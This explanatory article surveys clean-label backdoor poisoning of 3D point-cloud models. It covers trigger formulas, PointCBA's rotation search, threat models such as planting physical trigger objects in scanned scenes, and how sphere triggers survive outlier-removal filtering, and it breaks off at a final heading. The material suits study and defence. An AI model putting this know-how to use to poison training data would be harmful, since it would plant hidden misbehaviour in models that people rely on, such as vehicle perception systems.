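# Clean-Label Backdoor Poisoning of 3D Point-Cloud Models

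## Point clouds, the models that read them, and backdoor attacks

A clean-label backdoor attack on a 3D point-cloud model is a kind of data poisoning in which an attacker alters some of the training shapes but leaves every label correct. The trained model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose in advance. Researchers have published such attacks since 2021, at first against classifiers that name a single object and more recently, with *Mirage* (2026), against detectors that find objects in LiDAR (laser-ranging) scans of a scene. The basic idea comes from work on images, but the data and the networks are different enough that few image techniques carry over unchanged.

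### Point clouds and PointNet

A point cloud is a set of points in space, each with an x, y and z coordinate and sometimes an extra value such as colour or reflection intensity. A LiDAR scanner or depth camera produces one directly. For computer-aided design (CAD) models, researchers sample points from the surface, typically 1,024 per object. The points have no inherent order, so a classifier should return the same answer whatever sequence a file lists them in. Standard image networks depend on a fixed grid of pixels, which a point cloud doesn't have.

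Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, got round this with a simple design. Their network applies the same small learned function h to every point separately, which turns three coordinates into a longer list of numbers (1,024 of them). It then takes the maximum over all the points, entry by entry. This step is max-pooling. A maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so the whole cloud becomes one fixed vector, and a few ordinary layers, written γ, turn that vector into class scores:

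f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ( max( h(x₁), …, h(xₙ) ) )

Four points are enough to see what this does. Suppose that h simply hands back the coordinates (a real h is learned and far less tidy), and take

- P = (0.1, 0.2, 0.0)
- Q = (0.9, 0.3, 0.1)
- R = (0.4, 0.8, 0.2)
- S = (0.3, 0.4, 0.7)

The pooled vector is (0.9, 0.8, 0.7). Q supplies the first entry, R the second and S the third. P supplies none, so deleting it leaves the vector unchanged, as does adding a fifth point at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). But adding a point at (0.2, 0.1, 1.0) changes the vector to (0.9, 0.8, 1.0). Moving Q from x = 0.9 to x = 0.5 also changes the vector, lowering its first entry to 0.5.

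Qi and colleagues call the points that supply a maximum the critical points, and they prove that a cloud needs no more of them than the vector has entries. They present this as a source of robustness, and removing half the points did lower their network's accuracy by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which points to keep. But the same property means that a few points in an unusual place can affect the final vector at full strength, whereas averaging over 1,024 points would have nearly eliminated their effect. And since h is learned, training on poisoned shapes can adjust it until the trigger's points supply some of the maxima.

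PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling step. Three later networks, which recur throughout the attack literature, also use the points around each one. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies PointNet repeatedly to nested local regions. DGCNN, introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), links each point to its nearest neighbours and recomputes the links at every layer. *PointCNN* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2018) learns a matrix that weights and reorders neighbouring points before an ordinary convolution.

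### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that someone who trains an image classifier for a customer can return one that performs very well on the customer's own data but misbehaves on inputs the trainer chooses. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) and *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to point clouds, and each claimed to be the first to do so. In both, the attacker only needs to alter part of the training set and no longer has to train the model.

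The basic backdoor attack is label-flipping, which Xiang and colleagues illustrate with a pedestrian carrying a ball. The attacker takes some scans of pedestrians, inserts a small ball-shaped cluster of points into each, changes the label from "pedestrian" to "car" (the target class), and contributes the results to a training set. The victim then trains a network to match the labels, using unaltered training code. The ball is the only consistent difference between the pedestrians labeled "car" and those labeled "pedestrian", so the network learns to treat it as evidence for "car". Once in use, the model classifies a pedestrian with a ball in the right place as a car, but classifies other inputs normally.

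The attack differs from an adversarial example, in which an attacker alters individual inputs to fool a trained model. Xiang and colleagues point out that crafting adversarial point clouds usually requires the victim's architecture and parameters, and that clouds crafted on one network often fail on another, even when the two differ only in their random starting weights. Their backdoor attack requires no access to the victim model or the clean part of its training data. They train a surrogate model on their own data, use it to choose where to place the cluster, and report success rates of at least 87% across their experiments.

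The obvious weakness of this attack is the wrong label, since any reviewer can spot a scan that plainly shows a pedestrian but is tagged "car". A clean-label attack keeps the correct labels, but the network is then no longer forced to rely on the ball, because the object's shape already matches its label.

### A general formula for triggers

Li and colleagues, in *PointBA*, write the act of adding a trigger as one formula:

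G(X) = (I − Diag(d)) X A + Diag(d) B

X is the original cloud, a table with n rows (the points) and three columns (the coordinates). A is a 3-by-3 matrix that transforms the whole cloud, for instance by rotating it. B is a second cloud of the same size, which holds the foreign object. The vector d has one entry per point, either 0 or 1, and Diag(d) is the matrix with those entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. I is the identity matrix. The formula transforms the cloud with A, then replaces each point where d has a 1 with the corresponding point of B, so the number of points stays the same. Xiang and colleagues use a simpler operation, the union of the cloud and the trigger, which increases the number of points.

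In the four-point example, if A leaves every point where it is, d = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the first row of B is (0.2, 0.1, 1.0), then the new point replaces P and the pooled vector becomes (0.9, 0.8, 1.0). P contributed nothing to the original vector.

The formula gives two triggers. Setting A to the identity gives the "interaction" trigger, a small sphere near the object that takes up at most 5% of the points (51 of 1,024). Setting d to zero gives the "orientation" trigger, a slight rotation of the whole object; about 5° was enough for high success when the attacker could also flip labels. Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the total distance by which a trigger displaces a cloud. This limit grows with the size of the rotation, the number of replaced points and the distance between each replacement and the original point, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice keeps all three small.

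These triggers date from 2021. According to the survey of earlier work in *Information Blackhole* (2026), geometric preprocessing and data augmentation can weaken both the inserted clusters and the rotations. Li and colleagues had already found that random rotation about the trigger's axis during training was an effective defence against the rotation trigger. Later attacks bend the whole shape, change its spectral components, or alter the reflection intensity without changing the coordinates. *STONE* (2025) still inserts spheres, but varies them to steer inputs into many different target classes from a single poisoned model.

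### What the numbers measure

The poison rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker has altered. A clean-label attacker can usually alter only samples of the target class, so papers also quote the share of that class. For example, bathtubs make up 2.7% of the ModelNet10 dataset, so an attacker who poisons 50% of the bathtubs has a poison rate of about 1.35%.

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the poisoned model classifies correctly. It has to stay close to a normal model's accuracy, or the victim will notice something. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. For example, when Li and colleagues flipped labels on 5% of ModelNet10 and used the sphere as trigger, PointNet++ kept a clean accuracy of 91.9%, with an ASR of 97.5%.

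Papers differ in which inputs they count towards the attack success rate (ASR). Xiang and colleagues count only inputs from the source class, such as pedestrians. The formula in *PointBA*, taken literally, averages over every class, including the target. Tables are 9.8% of ModelNet10, so if "table" is the target, a model with no backdoor would score nearly 10% by correctly recognising tables with a ball beside them. The trigger also changes each shape's geometry, which might push some shapes towards the target even without poisoning. An unpoisoned-model control separates these effects from the effect of the poison by running the same triggered inputs through a model trained on clean data.

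### The object datasets

Most of the experiments use three collections of CAD shapes. Wu, Song and colleagues (2014), in *3D ShapeNets*, built ModelNet by downloading 151,128 models in 660 categories from public CAD websites. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at thumbnails and answered yes or no to whether each label fitted, and the researchers then went through the models by hand. A model with a flipped label fails this sort of check.

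ModelNet40 is the usual benchmark drawn from that collection. It has 12,311 shapes in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ModelNet10 is a ten-category subset with 4,899 shapes. ShapeNetPart comes from a different collection, ShapeNet, and contains 16,881 shapes in 16 categories. Li and colleagues train on 12,128 of these and test on 2,874; the remaining 1,879 are presumably a validation set. All three datasets contain single, complete objects without the gaps and noise of a real scan, which limits how well results on them carry over to sensor data.

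### Comparing and cleaning clouds

To judge how visible an alteration is, researchers need a distance between two clouds that ignores the order of the points, and they commonly use the Chamfer distance. *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction* (Fan, Su and Guibas, 2016) defines it as the sum of the squared distances from every point in each cloud to the nearest point in the other.

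Let the first cloud be (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and let the second be the same two points plus a stray one at (1, 2, 0). Every point of the first cloud has an exact match in the second, so that direction contributes 0. In the other direction, the stray point is 2 away from its nearest neighbour and contributes 2² = 4, so the Chamfer distance is 4. Many authors use an averaged version, which divides each sum by the number of points in its cloud and gives 4/3 here. The survey *3D Shape Generation* (2025) gives this version as the standard form. If the first cloud had 1,024 points, the plain sum would still be 4, but the averaged version would be about 0.004. Chamfer figures from two papers therefore cannot be compared without knowing which version each paper used. The distance also does not track human judgement very closely. A chair turned by 20° is still obviously the same chair, yet its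 Chamfer distance from the original is not zero.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) is the standard way to clean a cloud before classification. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used it as a defence against adversarial examples. For each point, SOR computes the mean distance to its k nearest neighbours. It keeps only the points for which this value is below a cut-off, which is the mean of the values across the whole cloud plus α times their standard deviation, where the user chooses α. If the mean is 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.01 and α is 2, the cut-off is 0.06. SOR would then remove a lone point 0.3 away from everything else, but it would keep a compact ball of points 0.02 apart, even in an odd position, because each point has close neighbours within the ball.

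The published results are consistent with this. Xiang and colleagues show that a filter of this type removes most randomly scattered extra points, so they match the density of their cluster to that of the object. Li and colleagues ran SOR against their sphere with the DUP-Net settings and found almost no effect on the ASR. The drop reached about 8% only when they raised k to 20.

### Who could insert the poison

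The publisher of a dataset has the most freedom because they control both the shapes and the labels. Training on public data is routine, and Li and colleagues name an untrustworthy public dataset as one route for their attack. A publisher could simply flip labels, but would have reason to use a clean-label attack instead because a careful user might check or redo the labels.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker is one of many people contributing scans to a training set collected from the public, and cannot see the others' data or control how the model trains. The attacker can flip labels only if the organiser accepts the labels submitted with the scans instead of having its own annotators assign them.

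The last candidate never handles the dataset. Xiang and colleagues note that a trigger can be a physical object, such as a ball, that the sensor captures along with the rest of the scene. Someone could get a trigger into the training set by leaving such objects where a company collects its data. Annotators would then label the scene correctly, so this attacker can only carry out clean-label poisoning.

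## What counts as a clean label, and why adding a trigger is not enough

### Two conditions

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) introduced the term "clean-label" for attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker has no control over the labeling and the altered image still looks correctly labeled to an expert. These two conditions usually hold together, but they have to be checked separately. Anyone can check whether an attacker edited a label by comparing the label file before and after. The only way to find out whether competent annotators would still give the altered sample that label is to show it to them.

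An unedited label does not always match the object, and a label that matches may have been edited. An attacker could replace all the points of a chair with the points of a table and leave the label "chair" in place, which would make the unedited label false. An attacker could also squash a chair until it looks like a table and change its label to "table", and reviewers would accept the new label.

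Later papers emphasize different conditions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) emphasizes the attacker's lack of control over labeling. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) requires every poisoned sample to appear correctly labeled to a human. *MetaPoison* (2020) is stricter and describes the poison images as appearing both unmodified and correctly labeled. A workable definition requires that the attacker change only the data and that a competent annotator who saw the changed sample would still give it the recorded label. The sample doesn't have to appear unmodified, because someone can notice a ball beside a chair and still correctly write "chair".

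An attacker who can only plant objects for a company to scan needs the annotators both to miss the poisoning and to assign the intended label. If they call the object something else, the sample enters training under that label instead.

"Competent annotator" is also a little vague. Researchers usually rescale CAD shapes to a common size, so a low dresser and a nightstand can produce very similar point clouds, and careful people might disagree about how to label even the unaltered shape. The annotator also does not have to be a person. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of malware datasets, where antivirus products often supply the labels.

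### Three hard cases

In *PointBA*'s clean-label variant, PointCBA, Li and colleagues rotate a shape by up to 25° before they insert the sphere. A chair that leans by 25° is still a chair, so a reviewer who asks only whether the label fits has no reason to reject it. It would fail *MetaPoison*'s stricter wording, since the other chairs in ModelNet stand upright and have no sphere nearby. Li and colleagues call the limit modest and say they chose it to keep the change unnoticeable, which seems optimistic for a dataset of aligned shapes.

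A label is still clean if the shape fools a network but a person would agree with the label. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds*, train a generator that deforms a shape until a cleanly trained network assigns it to a class of the attacker's choice, while a second objective keeps the Chamfer distance from the original small. One of the more conspicuous changes among the samples they display is a bent lamp pillar, and the object is still a lamp. A stronger deformation could make the label false. Tsipras and colleagues show the same risk with images, where increasing the permitted change takes a picture from slightly altered to visibly wrong. Even a shape that a person would label correctly could be mislabelled if an organisation labels its data with a trained network, since the deformation is designed to fool networks.

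*Mirage* adds a cluster of points to cars in LiDAR scans and leaves the class and the bounding box unchanged. A scene's annotation gives each object's class, position and size, and implies that nothing else in the scene needs a box. The class "car" is still correct after the change, and if the cluster lies inside the box, the box is too, so the example is clean-label. If the cluster sticks out through the roof, an annotator might enlarge the box to include it, so whether the original label is clean depends on what the labeling guide says about things attached to vehicles. A foreign object next to the car could need its own box if the dataset covers its class.

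### Poisoning without a trigger

The attack that gave clean-label poisoning its name is not a backdoor attack in the sense used for point clouds, because it has no trigger. The attacker picks one input that the finished model will meet, say a particular photograph of a fish, and wants the model to call it a dog. The fish photograph itself never changes. Shafahi and colleagues start from a picture of a dog and compute a poison image

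x* = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the fish photograph, b is the dog picture, and f(x) is the vector of features for x. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish (a feature collision). The second term, which β weights, keeps the pixels close to the dog, so that an annotator labels the image "dog". When the victim retrains the network's last layer, that layer has to put the poison on the "dog" side of its boundary, and the fish, which lies very close to the poison in feature space, tends to end up there too.

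Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poison image in each of their 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. However, they retrained only the last layer of an existing network, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it was bound to fit the poison. When they retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poison image barely moved the boundary. Instead, the early layers changed in a way that moved the poison's features back to the region of its own class. They then needed about 50 poison images, and their success rate was at most 60%. *MetaPoison* later reported success against networks trained from scratch, by approximating how the poison affects training instead of relying on a collision in a fixed feature space. Point-cloud attackers also face this harder setting, since Li and colleagues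 train their victim models from scratch.

This kind of attack lets the attacker control the model's output on one chosen input, without altering that input when the model is in use. A backdoor works on many inputs, but someone has to add the trigger to each of them.

Older poisoning attacks are meant only to make the model worse. Shafahi and colleagues cite a result in which altering 3% of a training set reduced test accuracy by 11%, even under strong defences. A victim can notice such a drop by testing the model on held-out data. The labels may all be true in this kind of poisoning too. *PointNCBW* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions "unlearnable examples", which are samples a dataset's owner has altered so that networks can't learn from them, usually to discourage unauthorised training. This isn't a backdoor either, because the model has no normal behaviour for a trigger to interrupt.

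### Which point-cloud attacks qualify

Published lists disagree about which point-cloud attacks are clean-label. *Mirage* lists PointCBA, MorphNet, IRBA, iBA and PointNCBW as clean-label. Wei and colleagues classify IRBA as label-flipping and call PointCBA the only clean-label method before their own. The original papers show that both lists contain mistakes.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced IRBA in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*. They rotate and scale a shape around several anchor points and blend the results into one smooth warp. They describe their setting as "poison-label", take samples from outside the target class, and relabel them as the target. In *iBA*, Bian, Tian and Liu (2024) pass each shape through a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and use the reconstruction errors as the trigger. They also change the label, call the attack "poisoned-label",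 and set MorphNet aside as clean-label work outside their scope. *Mirage* is therefore wrong about both attacks. Wei and colleagues had an advantage on IRBA because Kuofeng Gao, one of IRBA's two lead authors, also co-wrote *PointNCBW*.

The error may come from confusing an invisible trigger with a clean label. In IRBA, a poisoned sample could be an aeroplane warped too slightly for anyone to notice, but it would be labelled "toilet", the target class in the ModelNet40 experiments.

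Wei and colleagues overlooked MorphNet, which keeps the original labels and has "clean-label" in its title. PointCBA appears to have come before MorphNet, since Li and colleagues posted *PointBA* as a preprint in March 2021 and the MorphNet preprint followed in May. Tian and colleagues claimed that MorphNet was the first backdoor attack of any kind on point clouds. They don't cite *PointBA*, and the two groups may well have worked independently.

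| Attack | Label on a poisoned sample | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Changed to the target class | Label-flipping |
| PointBA with sphere or rotation (Li and colleagues) | Changed to the target class | Label-flipping |
| PointCBA (Li and colleagues) | Unchanged | Clean-label |
| MorphNet (Tian and colleagues) | Unchanged | Clean-label |
| IRBA (Gao and colleagues) | Changed to the target class | Label-flipping |
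| iBA (Bian and colleagues) | Changed to the target class | Label-flipping |
| PointNCBW (Wei and colleagues) | Unchanged, and never the target class | Clean-label |
| *Mirage* | Class and box unchanged | Clean-label |

PointNCBW poisons samples from outside the target class because its trigger pushes inputs out of that class instead of into it.

### Why a correct label leaves the trigger little to explain

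If a network can predict the label "car" from the car's shape, training does little to make it use the ball beside it. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by restricting the *BadNets* attack to images already in the target class. The attack mostly failed. Even with 25% poisoning (presumably of the target class), the ASR exceeded 50% for only one class.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the network gives each class k a score z_k and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax formula:

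p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the recorded label. Let the trigger add a weight w to that label's score when it is present, and nothing when it is absent. Then, for a triggered sample,

∂(−ln p)/∂w = −(1 − p)

so one step of gradient descent raises w by the learning rate times 1 − p. The push is large only if the network was getting the label wrong.

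| Sample with a ball | p for the recorded label | Loss, −ln p | Push on w, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily recognised car, labeled "car" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Car that is hard to recognise, labeled "car" | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian, labeled "car" | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

It would take 99 easy cars, but only about two hard ones, to match one mislabeled pedestrian. Training on the mislabeled pedestrian also lowers the trigger's weight for every other class, in proportion to the probability the network gave that class. If the network gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.98, the trigger becomes evidence against "pedestrian" almost as fast as it becomes evidence for "car". This effect is much smaller for an easy car, because the network gave all the wrong classes together a probability of only 0.01.

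The attack can also fail when the attacker uses the backdoor, because the ball then has to outweigh the shape of a pedestrian, which training on cars never required. Suppose there are only two classes and the ball raises the probability of "car" on a real car from 0.99 to 0.999. The odds rise from 99:1 to 999:1, a factor of about ten. If the odds of "car" for a pedestrian start at 1:99, placing the ball nearby raises them by the same factor to roughly 1:10. The probability of "car" is then about 9%, so the model still predicts "pedestrian".

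Now suppose the car was hard to recognise, and the ball raised the model's probability of "car" from 0.5 to 0.99. The ball has multiplied the odds of "car" by 99, which is enough to bring the pedestrian to even odds of being a car. If training continues until the hard car reaches 0.999, the factor is 999 and the model gives the pedestrian a 91% probability of being a car. These figures assume that the ball accounts for all of the improvement and has the same effect beside any object.

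The calculation for w covers a single training step, but the push changes over a whole run. An untrained network that spreads probability evenly over 40 classes gives the correct one 0.025. The push is then 0.975 even for a correctly labeled sample, so the ball can gain some weight before the network has learned what a car looks like. But the network is also learning the car's features during this period, and every car in the training set reinforces them, while only the poisoned cars reinforce the ball. The push from a flipped label also shrinks once the network has learned to use the ball, so the ratio of 99 to 1 doesn't hold for the whole run.

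Real networks also have no ready-made input that indicates whether a ball is present. PointNet has to learn one through h, and its later layers combine the pooled values in ways a single weight can't capture. The example explains why a bare trigger is weak, but it can't predict an ASR. A bare trigger still has some effect on point clouds. Li and colleagues added the sphere without rotation and measured an ASR of 23.8% on ModelNet10 and 19.0% on ShapeNetPart.

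### Remedies from images and video

Tsipras and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In the terms of the calculation, this lowers p and leaves the label alone. They did it in two ways. One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short code into a realistic image. They find the codes that best reproduce an image from the target class and an image from another class, mix the two codes, and generate a new image from the mixture, such as a frog with some of the features of a horse. The other takes a separately trained classifier with loss L and searches near the original image x for the version that it handles worst:

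x_adv = argmax L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This is the standard way to make an adversarial example, but the attacker uses it on training data. If the perturbation also works on the victim's network, that network will fit the image's content poorly and rely more on the trigger. Tsipras and colleagues report successful backdoors with both methods.

The two halves of the definition now conflict. A larger ε pushes the model to rely more on the trigger, but makes it less certain that an annotator would agree with the label. Hard samples may also attract attention. In a separate test of label-flipping, Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by loss. About 20 of the set's 100 poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss. Images that an attacker has made hard could also rank high, though a person inspecting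 them would find a true label.

They also changed the trigger, a small black-and-white pattern in one corner of the image. They made it fainter and repeated it in all four corners so that it would survive the flips and crops common in training. The attacker can still use the full-strength pattern later, when nobody is reviewing the data.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training images. They altered images from the target class to bring their features close to those of other images that carried the trigger. This is the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues, with triggered images in place of the single fish photograph.

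Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, combined hard samples with a stronger trigger. According to Tian and colleagues, the attack adversarially perturbs the target-class samples and optimises the trigger by attaching it to samples from other classes and adjusting it until a clean model assigns them to the target class. The trigger therefore pushes a model towards the target class even before poisoning, so w no longer has to start from zero.

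*Narcissus* (2022) requires only examples from the target class and alters at most 0.05% of the training data, or 25 images in a set of 50,000. Its reported ASR is 30 to 64 times that of earlier clean-label attacks, even though those attacks had access to the whole training set. Since an ASR can't exceed 100%, the earlier attacks must have scored below about 3.3% in that comparison, so the ratio is large partly because they did so badly. The paper leaves open why so few samples are enough. *Mirage* adapts the method to LiDAR by optimising a cluster of points until a surrogate detector confidently predicts "car" at the cluster's location.

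Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model matters more when the trigger is optimised. If an attacker tunes a pattern until one clean model classifies inputs containing it as the target class, other clean models may do the same. Part of the ASR would then come from an ordinary adversarial example rather than the backdoor.

Two of the image and video remedies did poorly when Tian and colleagues adapted them to point clouds, using PointNet and ModelNet40 with 2,048 points per shape. For the method of Tsipras and colleagues, they perturbed the shapes adversarially and rearranged 20 points into a straight line as the trigger. For the method of Zhao and colleagues, they optimised the positions of 20 points. The ASR, averaged over five target classes, was 11.7% for the first method and 18.3% for the second. Tian and colleagues used both as baselines for their own attack, and another trigger might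 have done better than a line of points.

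## Rotating samples away from their class before adding the trigger

PointCBA, the clean-label attack in *PointBA*, uses the same idea as the image attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Both make a correctly labeled sample harder to recognise, then add the trigger. Li and colleagues do this by rotating the whole shape rather than perturbing pixels. They chose rotation because earlier work, co-written by two of them, had shown that rigid transformations alone could fool the main point-cloud classifiers.

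### How the attack proceeds

The attacker first trains an ordinary classifier on the full training set. In the ModelNet10 experiments, the target class is "table", and the attacker picks half of the tables at random. For each one, the attacker uses the classifier to search for the rotation that moves the table's features farthest from those of the other tables. The attacker applies that rotation, then replaces a few of the points with a small sphere at a fixed position near one corner of the space. The label stays "table". The altered tables replace the originals, and the victim trains a new network from scratch on the modified training set.

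The published algorithm requires the attacker to have the whole training set and know the victim model's architecture, so it suits a dataset's publisher better than someone who contributes a few scans.

A rotation can change a shape's features without changing the shape, as the points P, Q, R and S show. Suppose, as before, that the network just pools the coordinates. Turning the cloud by 25° about the z axis preserves every distance between points, but it moves Q from (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.69, 0.65, 0.1) and R from (0.4, 0.8, 0.2) to about (0.02, 0.89, 0.2). The pooled vector changes from (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) to (0.69, 0.89, 0.7). If the attacker then replaces P with the trigger point (0.2, 0.1, 1.0), the third entry becomes 1.0. The trigger contributes the same value regardless of the rotation because the attacker inserts it afterwards. Wei and colleagues suggest that max-pooling is generally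 not robust to rotation, and that rotations cause similar errors in different networks because so many of them use it.

### The search for a rotation

Li and colleagues call this step feature disentanglement. For a target-class sample Xⱼ, the attacker solves

maximise over ωⱼ: Σ D( φ(Xⱼ A(ωⱼ)), φ(Xᵢ) ), with a rotation of at most 25°

where the sum runs over all the other target-class samples Xᵢ. A(ωⱼ) is the rotation matrix, φ gives the features computed by the clean model, and D is a distance between feature vectors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in the *Appendix of “PointBA”*, define it as

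D = ‖φ(Xⱼ A) − φ(Xᵢ)‖ / ‖φ(Xⱼ A)‖

Because D divides the gap between the two feature vectors by the length of the rotated one, the objective favours rotations that weaken the network's response, as well as those that change its direction. Suppose another table has a feature vector of length 5, and rotating the table changes only the vector's length. If the rotated vector has length 2.5, D is 2.5/2.5 = 1. If it has length 10, the gap is larger but D is only 5/10 = 0.5. By comparison, two vectors of equal length at right angles have a D of about 1.41.

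The appendix describes each rotation by an axis and one angle, so a single number is enough to limit its size. The clouds fit in a cube with sides of length 1, and a 25° turn moves a point that is half a unit from the axis by about 0.22 units (2 × 0.5 × sin 12.5°). Larger limits move the features farther but make the change to the shape more obvious, and Li and colleagues chose 25° as a compromise. They illustrate the choice with plots of the features but don't report ASR for other limits, so it's unclear how much a smaller limit would have reduced it.

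They use Bayesian optimisation because the objective is non-convex. It can have several peaks as the axis changes, and a search that only climbs from its starting point may stop at a low one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the rotations it has tried, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every other rotation. It then tries the one with the highest expected improvement:

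EI(u) = E[ max( g(u) − g*, 0 ) ]

Here g(u) is the objective at rotation u, and g* is the best value so far. Suppose g* is 1.2. A rotation certain to score 1.25 has an expected improvement of 0.05, while one with equal chances of scoring 0.9 and 1.4 has 0.1, so the search tries the riskier one. Li and colleagues start with 10 rotations and allow up to 30 further steps. The method doesn't depend on this optimiser. Wei and colleagues optimise a similar rotation by taking the best of 30 random starting points and refining it with gradient descent.

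### Why the attacker leaves test objects upright

When the victim's model is in use, the attacker adds only the sphere. Each poisoned table had its own rotation, so there is no single tilt to reproduce. The rotation was meant to make tables harder to recognise during training, and a chair that the attacker wants classified as a table has no table features to hide. The sphere alone is also more practical, since someone can put a ball near a chair without touching the chair.

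The difference between training and test might still weaken the attack. During training, the sphere appears only beside tilted tables, so the network could learn to associate "table" with the tilt as well as the sphere. An upright chair with a sphere would then have only part of the pattern the network learned. Li and colleagues could have checked this by measuring the ASR on tilted test objects, with and without the sphere, but they don't report such a test.

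### How much of the gain comes from the search

Li and colleagues compared three ways of preparing the target-class samples before adding the sphere, with PointNet++ as the victim model. The distance is the average value of their objective for a pair of samples.

| Preparation | ASR, ModelNet10 | ASR, ShapeNetPart | Distance, ModelNet10 | Distance, ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 23.8% | 19.0% | 0.66 | 0.80 |
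| Random rotation | 40.2% | 41.0% | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| Optimised rotation | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.40 | 1.21 |

Random rotation accounts for 16.4 of the 30.0 percentage points gained on ModelNet10 (55%) and 22.0 of the 29.6 gained on ShapeNetPart (74%). An attacker can apply it without a clean model, a search or the rest of the training set. The optimisation adds the other 13.6 points on ModelNet10 and 7.6 on ShapeNetPart.

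This doesn't refute the proposed mechanism, because random rotation also produces most of the increase in feature distance (69% and 61%), and the ASR rises with distance on both datasets. But three settings per dataset are weak evidence that distance itself raises the ASR, since the settings would probably rank in the same order on any other factor that makes a pose unfamiliar. The extra distance from optimisation also raised the ASR more per unit than the distance from random rotation did on ModelNet10, but less on ShapeNetPart.

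The comparison may also not separate the direction of a tilt from its size. If Li and colleagues drew the random angles uniformly between 0° and 25°, the average was 12.5°, whereas the optimiser could use the full 25° every time. Turning each table by 25° about a random axis would have been a better control. Without it, some of the apparent benefit of the search could come from tilting the tables further.

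I'm also not convinced by the step from "far from its class" to "hard to recognise".

 

Suppose a network computes two features and uses the first as its score for "table", while the only other class always scores 0. Ordinary tables have features (3, 3). One rotation moves a table to (3, 1) and another moves it to (1, 3). Both results are 2 away from the ordinary tables and have the same length, so the objective has the same value for both. But the probability of "table" stays at 95% after the first rotation and falls to 73% after the second, so the push on the trigger's weight is 0.05 and 0.27 respectively. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by maximising the classifier's loss directly. The ablation supports the broad claim that unfamiliar poses make a network rely more on the sphere, but it doesn't show that distance from the class is the right thing to maximise.

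### Success on other networks

PointCBA's ASR ranges from 46.8% to 82.5% across four networks and three datasets, and clean accuracy stays within 1.2 points of an unpoisoned model's. Wei and colleagues later retested the attack with a 1% poison rate and different target classes, and measured ASRs from 31.3% to 68.6%, with the lowest on ModelNet40. *STONE* calls the attack impractical and gives its original range as 45% to 66%, which leaves out the 82.5% on PointNet. *STONE* also mentions PointCBA-S, a stronger successor that works only on particular source classes.

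Those original results assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. Li and colleagues also crafted poison with each network and trained the other three on it, using ModelNet10:

| Victim network | Poison crafted with PointNet | Poison crafted with PointNet++ | Poison crafted with PointCNN | Poison crafted with DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.5% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 65.1% |
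| PointNet++ | 40.9% | 53.8% | 48.7% | 47.1% |
| PointCNN | 52.1% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| DGCNN | 46.6% | 38.3% | 43.2% | 46.8% |

The average ASR is 61.6% when the surrogate and victim share an architecture and 52.9% when they don't, which Li and colleagues describe as comparatively strong transfer. Random rotation is a more informative baseline because it needs no surrogate. On PointNet++, random rotation reached 40.2% and poison crafted with PointNet reached 40.9%, so the search gained almost nothing in that case. Poison crafted with PointCNN or DGCNN beat random rotation on the same victim by 7 to 9 points.

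### Moving or replacing the sphere

The sphere's position matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues shifted it at random, the ASR fell as low as 19.9%, below the 23.8% for a fixed sphere with no rotation. Some of that 19.9% may not come from the backdoor, since the published formula also counts correctly recognised tables. Varying the sphere's size had no such clear effect, and the label-flipping version tolerated changes in both position and size. Position probably matters because a fixed sphere always sends the same few values into the pooling step, whereas a moving one requires the network to learn many positions from samples it can already classify fairly well by shape.

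The trigger's shape matters much less. On PointNet++ and ModelNet10, Li and colleagues measured 53.0% with a cube, 50.6% with a cylinder and 45.9% with a single point. They argue that the single point is the greater threat because people would hardly notice it. However, outlier removal (SOR) would probably delete a single stray point, and they don't report testing that trigger against it.

Because the attack depends on position, it would be harder to carry out with a real ball, which is unlikely to be at exactly the same coordinates in every scan.

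### Training on rotated data

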